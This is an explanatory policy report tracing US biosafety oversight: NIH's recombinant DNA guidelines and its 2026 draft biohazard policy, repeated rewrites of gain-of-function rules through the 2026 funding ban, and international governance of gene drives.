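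NIH's withdrawal from oversight was uneven. After Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (2000) barred investigators from enrolling anyone until the RAC had completed its review. But as experience with gene therapy grew, pressure to reduce this extra layer of review returned. In 2018 NIH proposed to stop requiring researchers to submit trial plans and progress reports to it, because other federal rules already required similar information. The change took effect in 2019 and ended the RAC's role in gene therapy. Its successor, the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC), advises NIH on emerging technologies but does not review individual trials.

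James Wilson, who led the trial in which Gelsinger died, welcomed the change in an article called *The RAC Retires After a Job Well Done*. But Cargill (2026), in *Balancing Progress and Precautions with Emerging Biotechnologies*, argues that NIH eliminated three national mechanisms for guiding, monitoring and reviewing the technology, with worrying consequences. Her test case is xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people.

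The disagreement depends on what the second review was for. If it was only meant to catch unsafe trials, the FDA could do that alone once it had the expertise. But if it also gave the public and other researchers a chance to examine a new kind of treatment before it became routine, the FDA's confidential process did not replace it. NExTRAC may help with general questions, but it cannot provide that chance for a particular trial.

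### Rules for a technique

NIH adjusted the restrictions on recombinant DNA within a few years but kept the guidelines' basic scope for about half a century. The guidelines covered research that used a particular technique, regardless of how dangerous the organism was. Fredrickson noted that when the RAC met in February 1990, the definition of recombinant DNA had not changed since 1976.

NIH later extended the guidelines to related techniques. In March 2013 they began to cover synthetic nucleic acids, which are DNA and RNA that chemists build from scratch. By then laboratories could order sequences that they would once have had to cut from a living organism, and the danger of a sequence does not depend on how it was made. In April 2024, eight months after proposing them, NIH added requirements for laboratory work on organisms with gene drives (NIH, 2024). NIH could still amend the guidelines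 fairly quickly when a new subject fitted the existing framework.

The revised guidelines still did not cover a laboratory that grew a dangerous natural microbe without altering its genes, yet they required a laboratory that made certain routine changes to a harmless organism to get its biosafety committee's approval. There was a good reason for this in 1976, when the technique was new and people feared it might create unfamiliar hazards, whereas microbiologists had long experience with natural pathogens. The Falmouth workshop and the later safety record weakened that reason. If joining DNA usually adds little danger, then its use is a poor guide to how dangerous an experiment is. NIH relaxed its restrictions in response to the evidence, but it still used the joining of DNA to decide which experiments the guidelines covered.

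Natural pathogens were still subject to other oversight. Separate federal regulations cover a list of especially dangerous microbes and toxins, and laboratories follow a government manual on biosafety. The gap was in NIH's own system of committee review and incident reports.

Incentives probably help explain why the gap lasted. Anyone could propose an amendment, but scientists whose work the rules slowed had the strongest reason to do so. The K-12 exemption of 1981, for instance, began with a letter from representatives of local biosafety committees. Few people had a comparable interest in asking NIH to supervise experiments it had never covered. The open amendment procedure therefore made it easier to correct excessive restrictions than to find missing ones.

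### The proposal to cover all biohazards

On 9 September 2025, NIH announced that it would rethink its biosafety rules in what it called a year-long process. It held six regional listening sessions and received more than 200 comments, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. The draft appeared on 19 August 2026. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the guidelines entirely with a policy on research involving "biohazards". A separate federal policy from July 2026 covers the most dangerous experiments.

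NIH (2026) compares the present and proposed requirements. The main differences in scope and incident reporting are below. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, much like the old P1 to P4.

| | Current guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA | Laboratory work that may endanger human health and involves natural disease-causing microbes, genetically modified cells or organisms, toxins or prions |
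| Plants | Some work with modified plants needs committee approval | No coverage of modified plants, or of plant diseases that do not affect people |
| Incidents to report to NIH | Significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses | Possible or confirmed infections, escapes that could endanger the community, violations, all incidents at levels 3 and 4, and those at level 2 that need treatment specific to the organism |
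| Less serious incidents | Immediate report to NIH of any clear exposure at level 2 | Report to the institution only, if nobody needs such treatment |
| Public access to reports | On request, under freedom of information law | On the institution's public website |

The new scope would correspond much more closely to danger to human health than the old one. For example, NIH's incident reporting would for the first time include a worker's infection from an unmodified bacterium. NIH describes the wider scope as "all biohazards", but the draft would not cover ecological damage from a modified plant, even though NIH's present guidelines cover some of that research.

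The draft would also give local committees more discretion over lower-risk work. At present, a local committee needs NIH's permission to lower the containment for any project. Under the draft, NIH would make the initial decision only for the two most dangerous groups of organisms. The full committee must also now review each proposal that requires its approval, whereas under the draft one or a few members could approve specified kinds of low-risk research. These changes would continue the shift of the early 1980s, when NIH handed much of its routine supervision to universities.

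It is less certain whether universities can do the extra work. In NIH's *CSHEMA Summary* (2026), a record of comments from campus safety professionals, participants warned that smaller institutions would find a wider scope harder to manage. One suggestion was to fund biosafety programmes from a share of grant money. Participants also thought that people would be more willing to disclose incidents if they could report them anonymously. Publishing every report online would let outsiders see far more, but it might discourage some laboratories from reporting at all. The standard form required by the draft should at least make reports easier to compare. CITI Program's *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy*, a guide for research institutions, lists a centre to analyse the incident data among the proposals. Such a centre could regularly supply evidence for later revisions, whereas in the 1970s NIH had to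 gather that evidence through special workshops and experiments.

The draft would keep the oldest limit on NIH's power, which is that its rules bind only institutions that receive NIH funding. It would apply to all relevant research at those institutions, including projects funded by others, but a company with no NIH money could still ignore it. NIH asked for ideas on encouraging laboratories without its funding to comply voluntarily, much as it had invited companies to do in 1980.

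Comments closed on 19 October 2026. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled a final policy for that autumn, but NIH had not published one by early December. The new rules would take effect six months after publication. Even if NIH publishes them before the end of the year, the existing guidelines will remain in force until about June 2027, 51 years after Fredrickson first issued them.

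## Why has the United States rewritten its gain-of-function rules so often?

NIH kept the basic scope of its recombinant DNA guidelines for half a century, but American policy on gain-of-function research has changed repeatedly. The rules the White House issued in July 2026 replaced four earlier policies, from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and the 2024 policy had never taken effect. All of them addressed the same fear of an accident or misuse, and they differed mainly in which experiments they covered.

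Officials usually wrote a new policy after a controversy and redefined risky research in response to the experiments that had just caused alarm. The executive branch issued each policy and applied it mainly through research funding. Congress had not written the definitions into law, so a later administration could replace them without a vote.

| Date | Step | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|
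| February 2001 | Australian scientists publish the mousepox experiment | – |
| March 2004 | US government announces a biosecurity advisory board | 37 |
| September 2011 | A virologist announces a bird flu virus that spreads between mammals | 90 |
| January 2012 | Flu researchers begin a voluntary moratorium | 4 |
| March 2012 | First federal policy on dual-use research | 2 |
| October 2014 | Government pauses funding for some experiments | 31 |
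| May 2016 | Advisory board reports after a risk assessment | 19 |
| December 2017 | Health department issues a review framework | 19 |
| January 2023 | Advisory board recommends wider rules | 61 |
| May 2024 | White House issues a unified policy | 16 |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 demands a replacement | 12 |
| July 2026 | White House issues the replacement | 14 |

### Eleven years from the first warning to a policy

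The Australian team was trying to make a mousepox virus that would leave mice, a serious farm pest there, infertile. It accidentally produced one that killed even some vaccinated animals. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox. Later in 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and biologists began to discuss whether their publications could help an attacker.

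In 2004, a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink published a report listing seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, including any that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen easier to transmit. The Fink report also proposed a national advisory board, and the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in response. In 2007, the NSABB proposed a way for universities to screen for dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate research whose results could readily be misused to cause serious harm. The government did not adopt a policy for almost five more years.

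It took about three years from the mousepox paper to recognize the problem and another eight to decide what to do about it. For most of those eight years, officials had a description of the problem and a draft remedy, but no event forced them to act.

Two studies of H5N1 bird flu set off a dispute over gain-of-function research. H5N1 rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, told a conference that his laboratory had produced a version that could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had a similar result. NIH had funded both studies. *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, dates the wider use of the term "gain of function"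 to this dispute. It identifies two fears, that the virus might escape and that the published results might help someone copy it.

By the time the NSABB examined the studies, both teams had finished their experiments and submitted papers. In December 2011 the board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. But flu researchers and health agencies in other countries had good reasons to want those details, and nobody had a system for deciding who could see them. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. The NSABB reversed its advice in late March after reviewing revised manuscripts, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months.

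The dispute showed the disadvantage of reviewing research only after it is finished. Before a project starts, a funder can ask for a safer design or decline to fund it, but once the results exist, officials can only allow publication or try to suppress knowledge that several people already have.

Meanwhile, in January 2012, 39 flu researchers had promised to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days, but their moratorium lasted a year. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government released two further documents on risky research in February 2013, a month after the moratorium ended. Like the biologists who signed the Berg letter in 1974, the flu researchers halted a narrow class of experiments that they were best placed to do. The biologists used their pause to draft safety rules, but the flu researchers largely left that to governments.

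The first federal policy on dual-use research came out on 29 March 2012, while the NSABB was reconsidering the two papers. It required agencies to identify any projects they funded that combined one of 15 listed agents and toxins with one of seven listed effects. The policy came only six months after the H5N1 announcement, but 133 months after the mousepox paper.

### The funding pause and the 2017 framework

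The argument about flu experiments continued after the 2012 policy. In October 2014, after a series of unrelated accidents at government laboratories, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) announced a pause in funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or transmissible. The SARS and MERS viruses, which are coronaviruses that cause severe disease, were not on the 2012 list.

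Even a pause on three kinds of virus was hard to apply. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it believed were affected, then sent clarifications to some of them. The Congressional Research Service could not say for certain which of 36 initial projects NIH ultimately paused.

NIH used the time to commission a risk assessment from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which compared modified viruses with natural ones in more than 1,000 pages. Gryphon could estimate how much worse an outbreak from a modified strain might be, but the data on human error in laboratories were too poor to estimate reliably how often such an outbreak would happen. In May 2016 the NSABB recommended extra federal review for a small class of experiments, which it called "gain-of-function research of concern". According to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's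 audit office, GAO, the term covered research that could create a pathogen with pandemic potential because it was both highly transmissible and highly virulent, meaning that it causes severe disease.

OSTP turned this advice into guidance for all agencies in January 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, published its own framework that December and lifted the pause, 38 months after it began. No other agency developed a review process in response to the guidance.

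The framework applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A pathogen qualified if researchers had made it more transmissible or virulent and the result was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause severe disease. Officials at the funding agency decided which proposals met this description and referred them to a panel at HHS, which weighed the risks and benefits before the agency could fund the work. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, two of its scientific advisers, Lynn Klotz and Greg Koblentz, thought the principles reasonable but wanted a stronger review process, and noted that the rules had taken six years of debate.

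### How many projects did the 2017 framework catch?

The panel reviewed only "a handful" of projects and let almost all of them proceed unchanged, according to Britschgi (2025) in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, an article in the magazine Reason. Critics in the early 2020s usually put the number reviewed at three.

Critics concluded from this that the referral step had failed. The officials who decided whether to send a project to the panel worked for the agency that wanted to fund it, and a referral meant delay. But the number could also be low because few scientists proposed such experiments, or because some avoided them on account of the review. Three referrals would mean the framework worked if agencies had received only three qualifying proposals, but not if they had received fifty. HHS has not given the public enough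 information to tell which explanation is right. GAO found that the department shared figures on higher-risk projects with other parts of the government but not more widely. In 2023 GAO had also told HHS to adopt standard terms so that its agencies would identify such proposals consistently, but HHS had not done so by December 2025.

The best-known dispute concerned altered bat coronaviruses that the Wuhan Institute of Virology studied with NIH money. Some scientists argued that the 2014 pause should have stopped the work and that the HHS panel should later have reviewed it. Others replied that the experiment had not enhanced the virus, because the original could already infect human cells. NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the framework applied. Both sides knew what the laboratory had done but disagreed about the meaning of "enhance", which depends on the property being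 measured and the virus chosen for comparison.

### The 2024 policy and the order that stopped it

The NSABB began to reconsider the rules in January 2020 but paused the work so that its members could deal with the pandemic, as Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in the New York Times. COVID-19 also exposed a flaw in the 2017 definition, which required high virulence. The disease killed a small share of those it infected but spread so widely that it killed millions, and the definition might exclude a virus like that. The board's 2022 draft, described by Zimmer and Mueller (2022), therefore extended review beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate. Board members also discussed software that might help design a more transmissible pathogen.

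The final recommendations followed in January 2023, and OSTP issued a policy based on them in May 2024. The policy merged the dual-use rules and the pandemic framework into one system with two categories. The first covered experiments that paired an agent from a much longer list with one of nine kinds of result. The second covered enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential, whatever organism the researchers had started from, and newly counted resistance to existing immunity as an enhancement. Projects in the second category needed a review by the funding department. The policy was a compromise. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* article republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, reported that it would expand the number of special reviews but was narrower than a proposal from the previous year.

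Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had argued for tighter controls since the H5N1 dispute, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the riskiest projects. Other critics objected that agencies such as NIH would still decide which of their own projects needed the stricter review.

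Universities had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required OSTP to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, so nobody found out how well it worked. It was unclear whether the policies that the 2024 version had been meant to replace still applied in the meantime.

NIH responded quickly. On 7 May it stopped considering new grants for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which its *Implementation Update* identified using the order's list of seven outcomes. In June it announced that it would end support for such work in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. A month later it named 40 suspended projects. Even supporters of the order criticised the list, which included research on bacteria and fungi that posed little danger to the public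 but almost nothing on viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a prominent critic of gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that NIH's virology officers had "simply nullified the executive order" by not reporting their projects. Deliberate resistance would explain the omissions, but vague wording could also have led different officials to select very different projects.

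OSTP's deadline passed on 2 September 2025 without a policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH before it ended his contract that August, saw no practical reason for the delay. He had heard arguments about how much the public would see and whether officials could bypass the process on national security grounds. OSTP was also responsible for AI policy at the time, and Britschgi suggests that its leaders may have been focused on other things. The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order and 321 days late.

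### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. An experiment falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. First, it must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
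- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals or a serious loss of agricultural trade.

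A second class, *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, covers projects that "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes and the same scale of harm. The government may fund these after an outside review. The classification therefore depends largely on probability. A project is exempt from these controls if experts consider a listed outcome technically possible but highly unlikely, needs review if the likelihood is "non-trivial", and is ineligible for funding if the risk is "substantial". The policy doesn't define either boundary numerically.

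It also bans funding for life sciences research in countries of concern or by foreign institutions and individuals of concern. Funders may support other research abroad only after assessing the risk and the institution's oversight.

Before applying for federal money for any life sciences project, the lead researcher must decide whether it meets either definition and confirm the answer in writing. A designated official at the university must certify the application, and the university must attest that the researcher has classified the project correctly. If the project might meet one of the definitions, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise helps to write an assessment of its risks and benefits. The funding agency then checks the answers. Scientists who unexpectedly get a prohibited result must stop work immediately and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution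 that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

The new review body is meant to correct the weakness that critics saw in the 2017 framework. One panel will serve the whole government, and it may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that the rules did not apply. It has 90 days to review a normal case and 30 for an urgent one, and it must report to the public each year. It mainly checks that researchers have changed the experiment enough to keep it out of the banned class. The 2017 panel could approve a dangerous experiment if its benefits were large enough, but the new body isn't supposed to. A footnote makes this less clear by calling for officials to weigh the benefits of research that contributes to vaccines and treatments.

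The policy calls this panel an "independent third-party review body", which overstates its independence. The funding agencies will set it up, its members will include government officials and outside experts, and its recommendation will go back to the agency that wants to fund the project. Members must have no conflicts of interest, and the panel will be further from individual grant officers than the old arrangement was. But as Britschgi notes, fully independent oversight outside the department that pays for the research would require a law. The government settled the argument that Nickels described by giving national security projects a fast review rather than an exemption.

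### Did the agencies meet their deadlines?

The agencies had until 18 October 2026 (90 days) to establish the review body and until 17 November (120 days) to issue guidance to universities. Neither deadline appears to have been met. No agency seems to have announced the review body or named its members by early December. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes for its researchers, included NIH's 13 November guidance on a separate policy about ordering synthetic DNA, but for the gain-of-function policy it still told institutions to watch for agency guidance. The agencies could have set up the body without announcing it, but that would be odd because it has to report publicly.

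The second deadline is somewhat unclear because the policy's opening section gives 180 days for agency guidance, while its implementation section gives 120. The longer period would run until 16 January 2027. NIH's notice to grant holders, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses the shorter one.

NIH will not lift its suspension until both the guidance and the review body exist. Research that NIH flagged under the 2025 order remains paused, including projects that the review body might eventually clear. Officials introduced the suspension as a stopgap for the 120 days that writing new rules was supposed to take. It has now lasted about 19 months and has no fixed end date.

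### Lists of agents and definitions by outcome

The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy repeat, almost word for word, the seven effects in the 2012 policy, which resemble the experiments that the Fink committee listed. The main changes are that the government has dropped the list of 15 agents and replaced review with a ban on funding. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a move from a limited list of regulated pathogens to an approach based on the potential consequences of the research.

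Removing the list made the old wording cover far more research. "Altering the host range" of an organism, for example, includes adapting a human virus to infect laboratory mice, an ordinary step in preparing to test a drug. In 2012 the phrase applied only to work with anthrax, Ebola and the other listed agents. It now applies to any organism that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment, and only a judgement about consequences for society separates routine work from prohibited work.

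A scientist can check a list in a minute, and two officials who read it will normally agree on what it covers. But a list becomes outdated even when its wording stays the same, as the weight limit did in the hypothetical drone example. The 2012 list omitted SARS, and MERS was unknown when officials wrote it. The list would also not have covered mousepox, the virus in the experiment that began the debate.

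A definition by outcome can cover an organism that nobody has yet discovered. But it requires people to predict the result of an experiment, and scientists often run experiments because they cannot predict the result. The Australian team did not expect to make a deadlier virus. If an American laboratory ran the same experiment today, its lead researcher could honestly declare that the project was outside the rules. The rules would apply only once the mice had died, when the laboratory would have to stop and report. That duty still makes an outcome definition better than a list in such a case, but it can't guarantee a review before the experiment.

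A hypothetical project shows how much depends on the wording of the rules. Suppose a respiratory virus already spreads easily between people, sends some to hospital and kills about one in a thousand. A vaccine protects most of the population. A team asks NIH to fund work to create vaccine-resistant versions in a secure laboratory, so that manufacturers can prepare for changes that might occur in nature.

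| Rules | Main test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 framework | Would greater transmissibility or virulence produce a pathogen that spreads uncontrollably and causes severe disease? | No review by the HHS panel, because the virus is not highly virulent |
| 2024 policy | Would the change, including resistance to immunity, produce a virus that spreads uncontrollably and causes at least moderate disease? | Review by the department, which could allow funding with safeguards |
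| 2026 policy | Does the project seek one of the seven outcomes, and could it seriously harm society? | No federal funding |

Every row describes the same experiment with the same dangers. Officials could still argue about the classification. Under the 2017 rules, someone might reason that a virus able to infect vaccinated people is in effect more transmissible. Under the 2026 rules, the team might point to the footnote on vaccines and treatments, or redesign the work so that vaccine resistance became an unlikely side effect, which could turn a banned project into one that the government may fund after review. A version done entirely on computers would escape the ban unless it involved a country or entity of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy creates a group to monitor developments where biology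 and AI meet but does not prohibit using AI in hazardous projects.

A regulator can combine the two approaches by keeping a list for clear cases, applying an outcome test to unlisted organisms and updating the list often. The 2024 policy came close to this design. The government withdrew it a day before it took effect, so there is no record of whether laboratories could apply it consistently.

### Critics on both sides

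Supporters of tighter rules argue that although a laboratory accident usually harms a few people at most, one involving a highly transmissible virus could start a pandemic, so even a very small probability may be too much. They also doubt that the experiments are necessary. According to the Congressional Research Service, they argue that this research does not lead to vaccines or treatments and that other methods, such as computer modelling, could be as effective.

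Many virologists reply that viruses already mutate constantly in nature, and that a laboratory that finds the dangerous mutations first gives health agencies time to watch for them and vaccine makers time to prepare. They also argue that work under strict containment is much safer than waiting for an outbreak among unprotected people.

GAO reviewed literature from 2019 to 2024 and interviewed eight experts. It found that gain-of-function research had improved knowledge of how pathogens infect people. It also found broad consensus that the research can pose safety and security risks, but no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. The research has been useful, but a general promise of future vaccines is a weaker justification for a particular dangerous experiment in light of these findings. They suggest that reviewers should ask what the experiment would reveal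 that a safer one could not.

The 2026 policy has satisfied few people outside the government. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, welcomed it as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research (*Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya 2026), and the health department's preparedness office called it "a single, clear standard" (*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, ASPR). Lipsitch had cautiously supported the 2025 order, but he disagreed that the new policy was clear and thought agencies could apply it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (*New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, SEJ 2026). Another critic in the same article believed the government intended to chill all research connected with infectious disease.

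The American Society for Microbiology also objected to the breadth of the definitions. It warned that shutting down the research they describe would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service, that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The society represents people whose grants are at stake, but its complaint is hard to dismiss as self-interest because Lipsitch, who has spent more than a decade asking for stronger rules, shares its concern about vagueness. The severity of the problem will depend on the missing guidance, which could either narrow the definitions with worked examples or repeat them.

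Those who want tighter rules also worry about research outside the federal system. The 2025 order set a deadline of 1 November 2025 for a strategy on work without federal funding, and the Heritage Foundation complained in *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* that this deadline had passed too. The 2026 policy assigns the question to a working group. Universities that take federal money must report their privately funded gain-of-function projects each year. A company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, though refusing may count against it if it later seeks federal funds. NIH had the same difficulty with private companies in 1976.

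Some rewriting is healthy. Wolinetz (2024) argued in testimony to a Senate committee that oversight has to be flexible because policy seldom moves as fast as science, and that the American system had clearly been evolving as new threats emerged. The change between 2017 and 2024 fits that description, since experience with COVID-19 revealed a gap in the definition, an expert board proposed a correction, and OSTP adopted much of it. The change between 2024 and 2026 fits less well, because the government discarded a policy before it had produced any evidence about what worked.

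A statute would be harder to discard than a policy. Members of Congress introduced bills in early 2025 to ban grants to institutions that do some of this research or to create an independent board that would approve funding for it. But a statute would also be harder to correct, and a poor definition could last for decades, as the 1958 rule on food additives did. The 2026 policy requires OSTP to review it at least every four years, so the first review is due by July 2030. The next president takes office in January 2029 and could replace the policy before then.

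## Did gene drive governance arrive before the technology?

American officials wrote most of their gain-of-function rules after an experiment had already caused alarm. Scientists working on gene drives published a warning and a call for regulation earlier in the technology's development, in July 2014. That was eight months before anyone reported an insect drive made with CRISPR, the gene-editing tool that made gene drives feasible for many laboratories. Governments did not agree on international guidance for assessing the risks until October 2024, more than nine years after the first CRISPR drive in an insect, but nobody appears to have released an engineered gene drive into the wild yet.

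### From a proposal to caged mosquitoes

Certain natural genes copy themselves from one chromosome to its partner, so nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit them. In 2003 Austin Burt, a geneticist at Imperial College London, proposed using such genes to alter or wipe out wild populations, including the mosquitoes that carry malaria. He warned against using the method lightly. For the next decade, the method was too difficult for most laboratories. In 2011 an Imperial team got an engineered element to spread among caged mosquitoes, but only in insects specially prepared for it.

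In July 2014 Kevin Esvelt, then a biologist at Harvard, and his colleagues explained how CRISPR could produce gene drives in many species. At the same time Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published an article with Esvelt and others on the gaps in American and international rules. They wanted regulators to define the risk by what a drive could do to people or other species, whatever technique had produced it. The White House made a similar choice for pathogens in 2026, when it used outcomes rather than lists.

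The warning did not delay the technology. In March 2015 two biologists at the University of California, San Diego, reported fruit flies that passed an edited gene to about 97 per cent of their offspring. They had wanted a quicker way to breed mutant flies for research. By the end of the year other teams had working gene drives in two species of malaria mosquito. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London used a drive to wipe out small caged mosquito populations within 7 to 11 generations, and in 2021 they reported similar results in larger cages that imitated natural conditions.

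Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly a drive could spread. Suppose that it reaches every offspring, does its carriers no harm, and starts in 1 per cent of the gene copies in a freely mixing population. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1 per cent. Let *q* be the share of copies without the drive. In the next generation that share is *q*², because only an insect that inherits two copies without the drive can pass one on. After *n* generations the share is

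0.99^(2^n)

which falls below 1 per cent in the ninth generation. If a mosquito generation lasts about a month, the drive takes over in nine months. Real drives would do worse, because they can weaken their carriers, insects evolve resistance, and wild populations do not mix freely. Still, nine months is less than half the usual interval between meetings of the treaty that governs this technology.

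Esvelt changed his mind about how to use the technology. In 2017 he and a colleague argued that a drive able to spread without limit was unsuitable for most conservation work because it would probably reach places where nobody wanted it. They said researchers should develop drives that fade out instead. A binding rule based on the 2014 proposals might have needed revision within three years.

### Laboratory safeguards, expert reports and funders

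Researchers agreed on laboratory precautions within about four months of the fruit fly paper. In July 2015 more than two dozen of them, including Burt, Esvelt and the San Diego team, published a joint recommendation to combine several kinds of barrier whenever possible. Besides locking its doors, a laboratory might work where the species could not survive outdoors, or keep the parts of a drive separate so that an escaped insect could not spread it. The researchers disagreed about which precautions each experiment needed, but accepted that any single barrier could fail.

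The researchers' agreement was voluntary. In the United States, university biosafety committees already reviewed the experiments under the NIH Guidelines, but NIH did not add requirements specific to gene drives until April 2024, 105 months after the agreement.

Release raised a harder problem than laboratory work. *Governing Gene Drive Research and Applications* (2016), a chapter of a longer National Academies report, explains that regulators had managed modified organisms by containing them, whereas gene drives are designed to spread. Containment had let biologists put off estimating how much harm an escaped organism would do. For a deliberate release, regulators have to estimate the harm, even though nobody fully understands the ecosystem and the effects may be irreversible.

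In the full report, the National Academies found too little evidence to justify a release, but supported laboratory research and tightly controlled field trials. They recommended testing in phases, with a new decision at each one. In the United States, oversight would involve three agencies with different criteria for jurisdiction. The Food and Drug Administration oversees a modified animal if it counts as containing an "animal drug", the Environmental Protection Agency if it counts as a pesticide, and the Department of Agriculture if it might be a plant pest. The National Academies also wanted adaptable rules, since a rigid approach would soon be outdated.

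In 2014 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes, and a second edition in 2021 covered gene drives more fully. In December 2017 a group of research funders and supporters, including the Gates Foundation, published principles on safety, openness and consultation with affected communities. The principles are general and, like the NIH Guidelines, bind only laboratories that take the funders' money.

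These documents all came before any release, and experts could write them quickly because they didn't need governments to agree. For the same reason, none of them settles what happens when one country wants a release and its neighbour does not.

### How the treaty reached voluntary guidance

Gene drives fall under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty with 196 members, and its 2000 Cartagena Protocol on the safety of modified organisms. Under the protocol, a country can demand a risk assessment and refuse consent before anyone ships it a living modified organism for release. The protocol covered gene drive organisms from the start, along with every other modified organism, but its members had no agreed method for assessing a modified organism that spreads by itself.

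The United States has joined neither agreement. Yet *The De-Legalization of Novel Biotechnology Governance under the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Tsioumani and Rabitz, 2025) reports that American organisations dominate gene drive research. The treaty's influence on that research depends largely on the countries where Americans might want to release an organism.

| Meeting | What members did about gene drives | Months since previous step |
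|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Urged precaution over synthetic biology in general and set up an expert group | – |
| December 2016 | Noted that this precaution could apply to gene drives, but did not commission guidance | 26 |
| November 2018 | Set conditions for considering a release and a procedure for choosing guidance topics | 23 |
| December 2022 | Commissioned voluntary guidance, with a focus on mosquitoes | 49 |
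| October 2024 | "Welcomed" the guidance | 22 |
| October 2026 | Adopted new decisions on risk assessment and synthetic biology | 24 |

At a 2016 meeting in Mexico, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted *Synthetic biology*, a decision named after the treaty's broad term for newer kinds of genetic engineering. It stated that their earlier call for precaution "can also apply" to some organisms with gene drives. An attempt to start writing new risk guidance failed at the same meeting. Members of the protocol invited one another to send the convention their needs, views on gaps in the existing guidance and ideas for how to select topics. GMWatch's *Four steps forward one leap back on global governance of synthetic biology* (2016), a campaigners' account, described a "move backwards" in safety oversight.

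Two years later, in Egypt, environmental groups sought an immediate international moratorium on releases and experiments. More than 100 researchers, Britain's Royal Society and the African Union replied that restrictive wording would obstruct valuable research. Legal Planet's *No Restrictive Language on Gene Drives* (2018) reports that members rejected wording close to a moratorium at the urging of African states, which have the most to gain from malaria control. In decision 14/19, the members called for caution, scientific risk assessment and measures to manage the risks. They also asked, "where appropriate", for the consent or involvement of communities that a release might affect.

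Legal Planet also questioned why the convention was dealing with the subject, since the decision mentions neither cross-border risks nor any article of the treaty. The convention's institutions may have adapted to new knowledge and helped governments towards a common position or, less favourably, may have been public bureaucracies adding to their agenda. The favourable reading is more convincing for gene drives, because mosquitoes cross borders.

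The protocol's members agreed at the 2018 meeting on a procedure for choosing topics for guidance. A draft from the Convention on Biological Diversity required a topic to be one that countries considered a priority and that posed problems for existing methods. The candidates were gene drives and modified fish. In 2022 members chose only gene drives and told the experts to concentrate on mosquitoes.

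The resulting text is the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Additional voluntary guidance materials to support case-by-case risk assessments* (2024). In the Convention's *Risk assessment and risk management* (2024), a decision dated 30 October, members "welcomed" the guidance and invited governments to use it, but did not formally adopt it. A government may now treat the guidance as a recognised technique when it assesses an application, but is free to use another. The guidance also does not focus on rodents, although some researchers want to use gene drives to remove them from islands.

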